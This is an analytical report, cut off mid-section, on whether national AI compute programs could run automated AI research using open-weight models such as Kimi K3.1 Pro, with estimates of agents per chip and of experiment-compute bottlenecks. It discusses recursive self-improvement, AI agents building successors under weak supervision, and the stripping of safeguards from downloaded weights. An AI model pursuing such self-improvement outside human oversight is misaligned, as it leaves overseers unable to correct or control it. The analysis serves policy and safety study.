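# Could national AI compute programs run automated AI research?

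## What sovereign AI compute programs are and what is claimed for them

A sovereign AI compute program is a national or regional effort in which a government owns, funds, sponsors or hosts AI chips for stated national purposes. ("Compute" means computing power.) Governments have started many such programs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They range from a small section of a French supercomputer to planned Gulf campuses on the scale of power stations, and they usually serve ministries, universities and startups. A newer question is whether governments could also use these programs for automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The question arises because anyone can now download strong AI models, so a country with chips already has two of the things it would need.

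*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 185 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China in its August 2026 update. Of these, 59 percent concern infrastructure such as data centers, and the rest build models or datasets. The entry rules in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) are a fair working test of what counts as a sovereign AI project. A government must have signed a document, such as a contract or a formal agreement, and must have contributed money, land, tax relief or computing time. The chips must also be in the country, or in the region if several countries share them.

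According to CNAS, governments justify the expense by citing security, economic growth, language and culture, and unease about depending on the United States and China, which together hold 90 percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI. Nvidia, the largest seller of the chips, makes a similar case, telling governments that local data centers keep data under local rules and let them fit models to local languages and public services (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*). CNAS does not list automating AI research as a motive.

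### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022. Analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total processing speed.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators use fast links to connect hundreds or thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single job. The industry usually measures a data center's size in megawatts of electrical power, because power and cooling are harder to get than floor space. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. Its share of the servers, network and cooling roughly doubles that, so one megawatt can run about 700 H100s. Newer chips draw more power each but do more work per watt. Clusters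 for training the largest models can need hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). A megawatt figure gives only an upper limit on a site's computing capacity, because a site can have its grid connection and still be waiting for chips.

### Four forms of program

In the simplest kind of program, the state owns the chips. Adastra2, a section of a French national supercomputer in Montpellier, has 112 AMD chips, and CNAS lists the public body GENCI as its owner.

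Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government instead pays part of the bill when startups and researchers use chips in private companies' data centers. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes the mission as combining state-backed investment in national computing with model-building by private firms such as Sarvam AI.

A government can also work through a company it owns. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025 to build and run data centers, and Info-Tech Research Group's *A Sovereign AI Strategy Has Become a National Imperative* describes Humain as central to the Saudi effort.

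Finally, a government can host a foreign company's data center. The best-known case is the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which a photograph in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows under construction in November 2025. G42, a local company, is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. CNAS counts foreign partnerships only if a ministry, wealth fund or state-owned company is a party to the contract, an investor or a funder, which excludes ordinary commercial data centers.

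Real programs mix these forms. According to CNAS, a government department owns the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud and Oracle operates it. More than three-fifths of the projects in the index have a disclosed foreign partner, most often an American one, and Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data center shifts a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another without ending it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed reliance on foreign providers. The word "sovereign" in a program's name is therefore weak evidence about who can decide how its chips are used.

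### Weights, and three uses of a chip

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which Chatham House defines as the learned parameters that determine how the model behaves. A.X K1, a Korean model that a consortium led by SK Telecom built with government support, has 519 billion weights.

An open-weight model, such as A.X K1, is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse some of it or close accounts. A developer gives up those powers by publishing the weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also strip out the safeguards. Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models much better for a middle power than reliance on foreign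 proprietary ones, though still a dependence. A country can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but developers have no obligation to give it the next one.

AI developers can use the same chips for training, inference and experiments. Training compute is the computing power used to set a new model's weights in a full-scale run. The main training run of A.X K1 used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, and the largest models take far more compute. Inference compute is used to run a trained model. Experiment compute is used for smaller training runs and tests, in which researchers check whether an idea works before trying it in a full-scale run.

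A research agent is a running copy of a model that has tools, such as a code editor and access to a cluster, and works on research tasks with little supervision. Agents use inference compute while they think and write code, and experiment compute to test their ideas. A chip cannot run a model and an experiment at the same time, so a country that filled its whole cluster with agents would have no compute left for their experiments.

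### What automated AI research means

Definitions of automated AI research vary. The interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used a loose one, AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. Automated research already exists by that definition. The researcher Daniel Eth's stricter definition requires systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. The useful threshold for judging a national program lies between the two, at AI systems that do most of the work of proposing ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results.

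The leading companies have made substantial progress toward automating AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its own research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, expects the whole process to become automatic. The researchers in the interview study disagreed about both the timing and the consequences.

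Chan and colleagues are most concerned about a feedback loop in which better AI systems make better researchers, which then produce still better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1964, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort put into it doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1. If r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.

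Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate from limited data that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at those values, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. That is a big assumption, because a shortage of experiment compute, tasks that are hard to automate, or long training runs could each slow progress.

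### Why it might matter who can run it

If automated AI research works even moderately well, the countries that have it could pull away from those that don't. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or strike first. Forethought, a research group, expects American companies to build superintelligence in American data centers under American law, with middle powers "left in the dust" by default.

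Open-weight models complicate that forecast. If one becomes able to automate AI research soon after the closed laboratories' models do, anyone with enough chips could start their own loop of AI self-improvement. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wants to "democratize" self-improvement to avoid an imbalance of power, and Chan and colleagues grant that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks between states. But it would also multiply the number of places where AI systems build their successors under uncertain supervision, and an agreement among a few American companies to go slowly would not bind these new developers.

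Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from four to ten months. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Semafor reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. Some forecasters expected the gap to widen as the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* argues that this prediction has fared badly so far.

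These lags understate how far behind the open models are, for two reasons. First, they compare released models, but companies use their newest systems for internal research before releasing them. Second, if the leaders speed up, the same lag in months represents a larger gap in progress. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* that non-democratic governments with large data centers on their territory could seize them and use the AI inside. He ranks this well below the danger from China, because running a frontier model "does not confer the ability to push the frontier". That is true as long as pushing the frontier takes a few thousand people with rare skills who work elsewhere. Automated AI research would weaken that assumption, because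 the model could then do much of the work of the researchers these governments lack.

### The claim as seven premises

The claim is that some government outside the United States and China could automate AI research using published models and the chips in its sovereign program. This is true of a given program only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. Somebody has published the weights of a model that can do most of the work of AI research.
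2. The program's cluster can run enough copies of that model to amount to a serious research staff.
3. Enough chips are left over for the experiments those agents want to run.
4. The chips are usable capacity, meaning that they are installed, powered and not committed to other customers.
5. The government has the power to direct them, even if the owner, the operator or a tenant (a company renting space in the data center) would rather it did not.
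6. The law allows it, including the US export rules that govern most advanced chips.
7. The government decides to do it, and gives the project chips that other users were counting on.

The premises about the model, the agents and the experiments are engineering questions that one can in principle answer with benchmarks and arithmetic. The premise about the model is also partly political, because a capable open model exists only if a developer, most likely a Chinese or American one, chooses to release it. Usable capacity depends partly on construction and power lines and partly on who has already leased it. The power to direct the chips, the legal permission and the decision itself are entirely political.

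A program can do well on one premise and badly on another. The French state can decide what Adastra2 does without asking a foreign company, but 112 chips are too few to run many automated researchers. Stargate is much bigger, but American companies are to run it.

The argument also requires all seven premises to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all seven would hold only about 21 percent of the time. In practice the premises are not independent. A government that badly wanted automated research could buy out tenants, rewrite contracts or, in Amodei's scenario, take over the building, so a firm decision would make usable capacity and control easier to get. But the country might also lose its American export licenses as a result.

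## How many research agents a cluster can run on open-weight models

### The best models a government can download

At the end of 2026, the best model a government could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot began selling access to it on October 23 and released the weights on November 4 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On December 3, it led all open-weight models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026).

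Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3, the company's July model, with much more post-training. In post-training, which follows the main training run, developers have a model practice tasks such as coding and reward it for success. Because the underlying model is the same, measurements of how fast K3 runs should also hold for K3.1 Pro.

Most of Kimi's rivals are also Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights, compared with Kimi's 2.8 trillion, and GLM 5.3, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.5 have fewer than 800 billion each. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measures how well various chips run all of these models. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) covers an American alternative, Meta's Muse Spark Open, in a later round. An American model could matter to a Gulf state whose agreements with Washington restrict Chinese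 technology.

In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro was level with the best closed models at coding. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line tasks, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. No earlier open-weight model had done so well against frontier models.

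Open models still trail closed ones. The four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models used to be much further behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips, compared models on a scale where the best result of each era counts as 100. Llama-2-70B, an early open model, scored 39.9 when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o were within two points of each other. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead again by continuing to train their models directly on feedback from users. A developer that publishes its weights gets less of that feedback, because many people run the model elsewhere.

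Downloading K3 also means accepting the Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot wrote itself instead of using a standard open-source license such as MIT or Apache. According to Moonshot AI, the license allows users to run, deploy, fine-tune (train further) and modify the model, subject to its terms. Those rights cover most of what a research program would want to do. The chip-rental company CoreWeave requires customers to bring their own weights and a valid license, so a government that rented chips there would have to settle the terms with Moonshot first. The license is only a legal limit, because Moonshot cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

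### What it takes to run an agent

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the chips read weights from memory and calculate with them. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Most of the weights are in 896 blocks called experts, and each token passes through 16 of those plus 2 that are always on. The model therefore needs enough memory for all its weights, while the amount of calculation per token depends on how many are active. K3 has more weights in total than DeepSeek V4 Pro and also uses more per token, since DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion.

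A cluster first needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. The weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro each take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, another company that rents out chips. Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Quilici and colleagues found that a server with eight B200s, the slightly older version, has too little memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a program with H100s would need 20 of them just to hold the weights. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips, but CoreWeave runs K3 on as few as eight, so a rack of 72 chips can hold nine copies.

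But many agents can share one copy of the weights. Reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic for one token, so operators have the chips work out the next token for many agents at once, which is called batching. A bigger batch increases the total number of tokens a chip handles but makes each agent wait longer for its own. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives 7,855 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 30 tokens per second, 4,051 when each gets 100, and 2,027 when each gets 200. Moonshot offers its customers the same trade-off, charging about twice as much for a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast.

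Batch size depends largely on how much text each agent has accumulated. A model has to relate every new token to everything earlier in the session (the context). To avoid recomputing intermediate results for the whole context at each new token, the server stores them in an attention cache, also called a KV cache. Every agent needs its own cache, which grows with the context.

Coding agents build up very long contexts because every file they open and every error message they receive stays in the session. Quilici and colleagues recorded real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found that the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of the input repeats the previous request, so a server that still has the results from that request in its cache can skip most of the work. In one test on AMD chips, recomputing 32,000 tokens took about 2.5 seconds, while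 fetching the stored results from the server's ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds.

Moonshot designed K3 to keep this cache small. In 69 of the model's 93 layers the cache has a fixed size, and only the other 24 layers store data for every token. The published configuration implies a cache of roughly 4 gigabytes for a context of 142,000 tokens, at 16 bits per stored number. A server with eight B300s has about 740 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for about 180 caches of that size. But the simplest way of dividing a model among eight chips puts a full copy of every cache on each chip, leaving room for only about 20. Better ways of dividing and storing caches exist, and programmers were still working on them in late 2026, so any figure for agents per chip goes out of date quickly.

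H100-equivalents count only processing speed, so they are a poor guide to how many agents a cluster can run, which depends heavily on memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as processing speed.

### From chips to agents

The number of agents comes from a short formula:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip × utilization ÷ tokens per second per agent

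"Chips" here means the chips that run models, excluding any that the program sets aside for experiments. Utilization is the share of the benchmark speed that a cluster sustains over weeks of real use, with failed chips, restarts and uneven demand. The examples below assume 70 percent utilization, which is a guess.

The formula only works if both token figures count the same kind of token. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens per second per chip for the GB300, a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked chips, at a speed of 50 tokens per second per user. The 8,047 includes input, nearly all of it from the cache, while the 50 counts only output, so dividing the first by the second gives 161 agents per chip, which is far too high. At the median request size in Claude Code sessions, about one token in 320 is output. That leaves 25 output tokens per second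 per chip, half of what one agent uses while writing. The real number of agents per chip is higher than one half, since agents spend part of their time waiting for tools and some outputs are far longer than the median.

Tests that count agents directly are a safer starting point. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one that replays recorded sessions of agents fixing public software, adding agents until replies become too slow. Nvidia reports that each GB300 supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second, which implies up to 1,725 written tokens per second per chip. The conditions were favorable because Nvidia had tuned the system itself, the average context was only about 27,000 tokens, and the simulated tools typically took one second to respond.

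CoreWeave's test of Kimi K3 is probably closer to long research sessions. CoreWeave ran agents with long, heavily reused contexts on 16 GB300s and reached 32 users, or two per chip. That was the highest load it tried, so the limit may be higher. On the GB200, which has less memory, the system was too slow for interactive use at 32 users, and the practical limit was about half that. If each agent gets 50 tokens per second, two agents per chip would write a total of 100 tokens per second.

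With 1,000 chips, the favorable case gives 1,000 × 1,725 × 0.7 ÷ 30, or about 40,000 agents. The long-context case gives 1,000 × 100 × 0.7 ÷ 50, or 1,400.

| GB300 chips running models | Favorable case: DeepSeek V4 Pro, shorter contexts | Long-context case: Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 agents | 1,400 agents |
| 35,000 | 1.4 million agents | 49,000 agents |
| 100,000 | 4 million agents | 140,000 agents |

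Even 1,400 agents is a lot, since pushing the frontier currently takes a few thousand people and agents can work day and night. So a program with about a thousand current chips could run enough agents for a serious research staff, if the agents were good enough researchers.

Both cases may understate how many AI research agents a cluster can run. An agent that starts a six-hour training run generates no text while it waits for the results, so the chips can serve other agents. The server would probably discard the waiting agent's cache (Anthropic keeps one for five minutes by default) and have to rebuild it later, but that takes little chip time compared with six hours of sitting idle.

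For a data center whose size is known only in megawatts, Nvidia's figure is 61,400 DeepSeek agents per megawatt. But Artificial Analysis counts only the power the chips draw, which is about half of a site's total, so a megawatt of site power would support closer to 30,000 agents, before accounting for utilization.

### Which input matters most

The number of agents a cluster can run depends most on tokens per second per chip, which varies widely between chip generations. In one test, the H200, an H100 with more memory, supported 1.4 DeepSeek agents, while the GB300 supported 57.5. That is a 41-fold difference, although the chips' raw processing speeds differ less than tenfold.

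The H200 is close to useless for running Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 70 tokens per second for an H200, input included, against 2,982 to 11,814 for a GB300, depending on the speed per user. The gap is partly due to software. Quilici and colleagues point out that developers have put little effort into tuning K3 for Nvidia's older chips. A government that bought H100s or H200s in 2024 would do better with a smaller model. AMD's MI355X reaches about a fifth of the GB300's throughput on K3. If the 112 AMD chips in France's Adastra2 reach the same throughput as the MI355X, they could run about 30 K3 agents in the long-context case.

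On the same chip, the choice of model and the length of the sessions matter almost as much. The favorable case has 29 times as many agents as the long-context case, and context length alone does not explain the difference. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 DeepSeek sessions on eight B300s, or 48 per chip, with a median input of 88,000 tokens per request. They did this at the high-throughput end of their tests, where replies tend to be slow. DeepSeek's fewer active weights, its compact cache and the operator's tolerance for slow replies probably account for much of the difference. A research program can tolerate slow replies if it runs agents overnight.

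Running each agent faster greatly reduces the number of agents but has a smaller effect on their total output. In the B300 figures for K3, raising the speed per agent from 30 to 200 tokens per second cuts the number of agents by a factor of about 26, but each remaining agent works almost seven times as fast, so total output falls only by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* shows a similar pattern on the GB300, with about 63 sessions at 57 tokens per second and 8 at 154. Utilization matters much less than any of these, because a realistic range of 50 to 90 percent changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

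Newer hardware will again raise the number of agents a cluster can run. Nvidia (2026) announced in November that its Vera Rubin system, the successor to the GB300, led on agentic inference in the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark. Nvidia also reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user. That figure is a maximum reported by the seller, so the typical gain is probably smaller, but a program still choosing chips could gain more by waiting a year than by buying several times as many now.

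### Many copies are not many researchers

A hundred thousand copies of one model will not make progress a hundred thousand times as fast as one copy. The copies share the same training and therefore the same blind spots, many would try the same ideas, and some problems can't be solved until others have been. Economists often model this crowding by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, for example, 100 times as many agents produce only 10 times the progress, and going from 1,000 chips to 100,000 helps much less than the table suggests. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, the returns to research effort, presumably include some of this effect already, but real research effort grew over years, not overnight. A program could reduce the crowding by running fewer agents at higher speed. Crowding is a good reason to doubt that a giant cluster's advantage is proportional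 to its size, but it is a weaker objection to a small cluster, because human organizations already coordinate 1,400 researchers.

### Whether open models can do the research

It is harder to establish whether each agent is any good at AI research. Coding scores are weak evidence, since writing code to a specification is only part of the job. A more relevant test is MLS-Bench-Lite, a set of 30 tasks in which an agent has five hours to invent machine-learning methods that generalize and scale. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 48.3. The model seems to do worse as jobs get longer. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older edition of the command-line test, but 42.0 on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long software projects with checks against cheating. The two tests differ in more than length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

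Moonshot also describes an experiment that looks more like research. It had K3.1 Pro build a simulator of human walking from an open-source anatomical model with 402 muscle components, then train a controller to make the simulated person walk. Over 167 assignments and 420 independent reviews, K3.1 Pro analyzed results, diagnosed problems and revised the controller. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. When the arms would not move properly and changing the training rewards did not help, K3.1 Pro stopped adjusting the rewards and ran separate tests of how the simulator behaved.

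In that test, the agent ran experiments and changed its method after a failure, which weaker agents often don't do. But this is a single internal test that the developer chose to publish, and a walking controller has a clear measure of success. Much of AI research involves deciding which question is worth the compute, or noticing that a promising result comes from a bug.

At Anthropic, AI systems completed only 26 percent of research and development largely on their own in August. Anthropic can use models it has not yet released, and it has built its own tools around them. If open models trail released closed models by four to ten months, K3.1 Pro is roughly comparable to the closed models of January to July. A national program that used K3.1 Pro for its research should therefore expect the model to complete well under half of the work largely on its own, and probably less than Anthropic's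 share.

So the first premise, that somebody has published a model able to do most of the work of AI research, did not hold in December 2026. It could become true fairly soon. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to ten months, and Moonshot or a rival is still publishing its best weights, an open model would reach that level within a year of the first closed one. In the meantime, K3.1 Pro can write the code, run the experiments and make a first attempt at interpreting the results. A government would still need human researchers to choose the problems and catch the mistakes, and few of the governments with large chip programs have many such researchers.

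## Compute for experiments and the scale that would count as enough

A research agent can propose and code a change to how models learn, but the only reliable way to find out whether the change helps is to train a model with it and test the result. A method that works in a small model often fails in a large one, for reasons that are hard to foresee. So every agent needs compute for experiments as well as for inference, and the two must share the same chips.

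A rough calculation shows how quickly agents can run short of compute for experiments. The 73-day training run of the Korean model A.X K1 used up to 1,536 chips, and a program with that many chips for experiments could repeat the run five times a year. If each experiment needed only a thousandth as much compute, the program could run 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. In long sessions, 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips can run 1,400 agents, each of which would get one experiment about every 100 days.

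### Where laboratories' compute goes

The best-known example is OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference for customers. Press reports had put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

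OpenAI spent only about a tenth of the R&D money, some $500 million, on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and models that were never released. The training run for GPT-4.5, the largest released model, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five months.

The pattern at OpenAI also appears at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models that disclosed their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took about 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). In theory, a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that theory, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting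 over 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

The leading laboratories have continued to use at least half of their compute for R&D, even as their customers have multiplied. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent roughly $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A government cluster with no paying customers could in principle use all its chips for research.

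These accounts do not separate the experiments from the agents that help run them. The agents' share was probably negligible before 2025, but it is growing fast. According to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

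A researcher who is short of compute can choose experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from each result. If agents can do this well enough, a country with few spare chips could still make fast progress. Otherwise, most of the agents will spend their time waiting for compute.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one to combine research compute K and labor L into research effort F:

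F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute relative to labor, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can add to output. If σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

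The table shows how much research effort increases when labor grows but compute does not, assuming the two inputs start equal and have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

If a program's stock of chips stays fixed and the elasticity is 0.5, adding agents can at most double research effort. With an elasticity of 2.58, a hundredfold increase in agents would raise research effort greatly on the same chips.

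The elasticity also determines whether AI progress can accelerate itself without new hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate θA^φF^λ. The constant θ (theta) sets only the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ (lambda), which is below 1, accounts for crowding among researchers. When σ is above 1, progress explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), are above 1. When σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, r has to be above 2, which is higher than Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. When σ is below 1, φ has to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then also set off an explosion.

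To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated each company's headcount, pay, computing prices and compute, then measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as researchers became more expensive relative to chips. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

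They then tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements.

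The same history supports both answers. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like they were substituting computing for researchers. But the largest models grew so fast that a single experiment at that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that their researchers needed them.

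Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of 2.58 drops to 1.49 when they use only data since 2020, and to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1, when they calculate computing prices another way.

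Another problem is that compute per researcher rose throughout the period, whereas automated research would lower it by suddenly giving a laboratory many more researchers and no more chips. No company had experienced this by 2024. Agents could probably save a lot of compute at first by dropping badly designed experiments, but much less after that. If so, σ would be high for the first few hundred agents and low for the next hundred thousand.

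Work since then has mostly defined the problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates four possible bottlenecks: human labor, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute. A program could have enough chips to test ideas but too few to train a large model using the ideas that worked. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiment compute by design and covers only when AI labor can replace human labor, so an optimistic answer there would not rule out a compute bottleneck.

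Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that most models also overlook the difficulty of dividing research into pieces, coordinating the work and combining the results. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes his argument as saying that doubling the number of virtual researchers will not keep speeding up progress by the same proportion. Experiments add to this difficulty, because researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next, and a training run takes time however many agents are available.

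### Smaller experiments and better algorithms

The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers don't have to test ideas at full size. If results from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute carry over to the large model, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier on the number of experiments. A fixed multiplier does not change the conditions for an explosion, because it only increases the number of experiments the laboratory starts with. The multiplier would matter more if agents became better than people at using small models to predict how large ones will perform. It would then rise as the agents improved, so their thinking would in effect allow the laboratory to run more experiments.

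For a national program, even a fixed multiplier matters a great deal, because it determines whether 1,536 chips provide five useful experiments a year or 5,000. Laboratories rely on small tests, but they also pay for "derisking runs", experiments that prepare for a final training run. They would have less need to spend money on these runs if small tests were fully reliable.

Another reply is that agents could find more efficient algorithms. If one halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Whitfill and Wu answer that the discovery also makes the final training run twice as effective. A lab that always builds the best model it can will then want to test ideas on better models too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

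That answer applies less well to a government with a fixed goal. If it wanted a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro that was cheaper to run or better at a national language, each gain in efficiency would let it run more experiments of the size it needed. The drawback of a fixed goal is that the leading laboratories keep moving ahead.

Some kinds of AI research also need very little experiment compute. An agent that rewrites the code for a common calculation can time the new version in minutes on a few chips. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. A small program would do best to start with work like this, where checking results takes little compute.

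Agents might also waste less of the compute they get. Denain and Wu point out that R&D tends to use chips less fully than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Agents that work all night could fill some of those gaps. Even doubling efficiency this way would be a small gain compared with the difference in size between national clusters and those of frontier laboratories.

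### From megawatts to chips

A data center's electrical power gives an estimate of its chips:

H100-equivalents = IT power in watts ÷ watts per chip × speed of each chip relative to an H100

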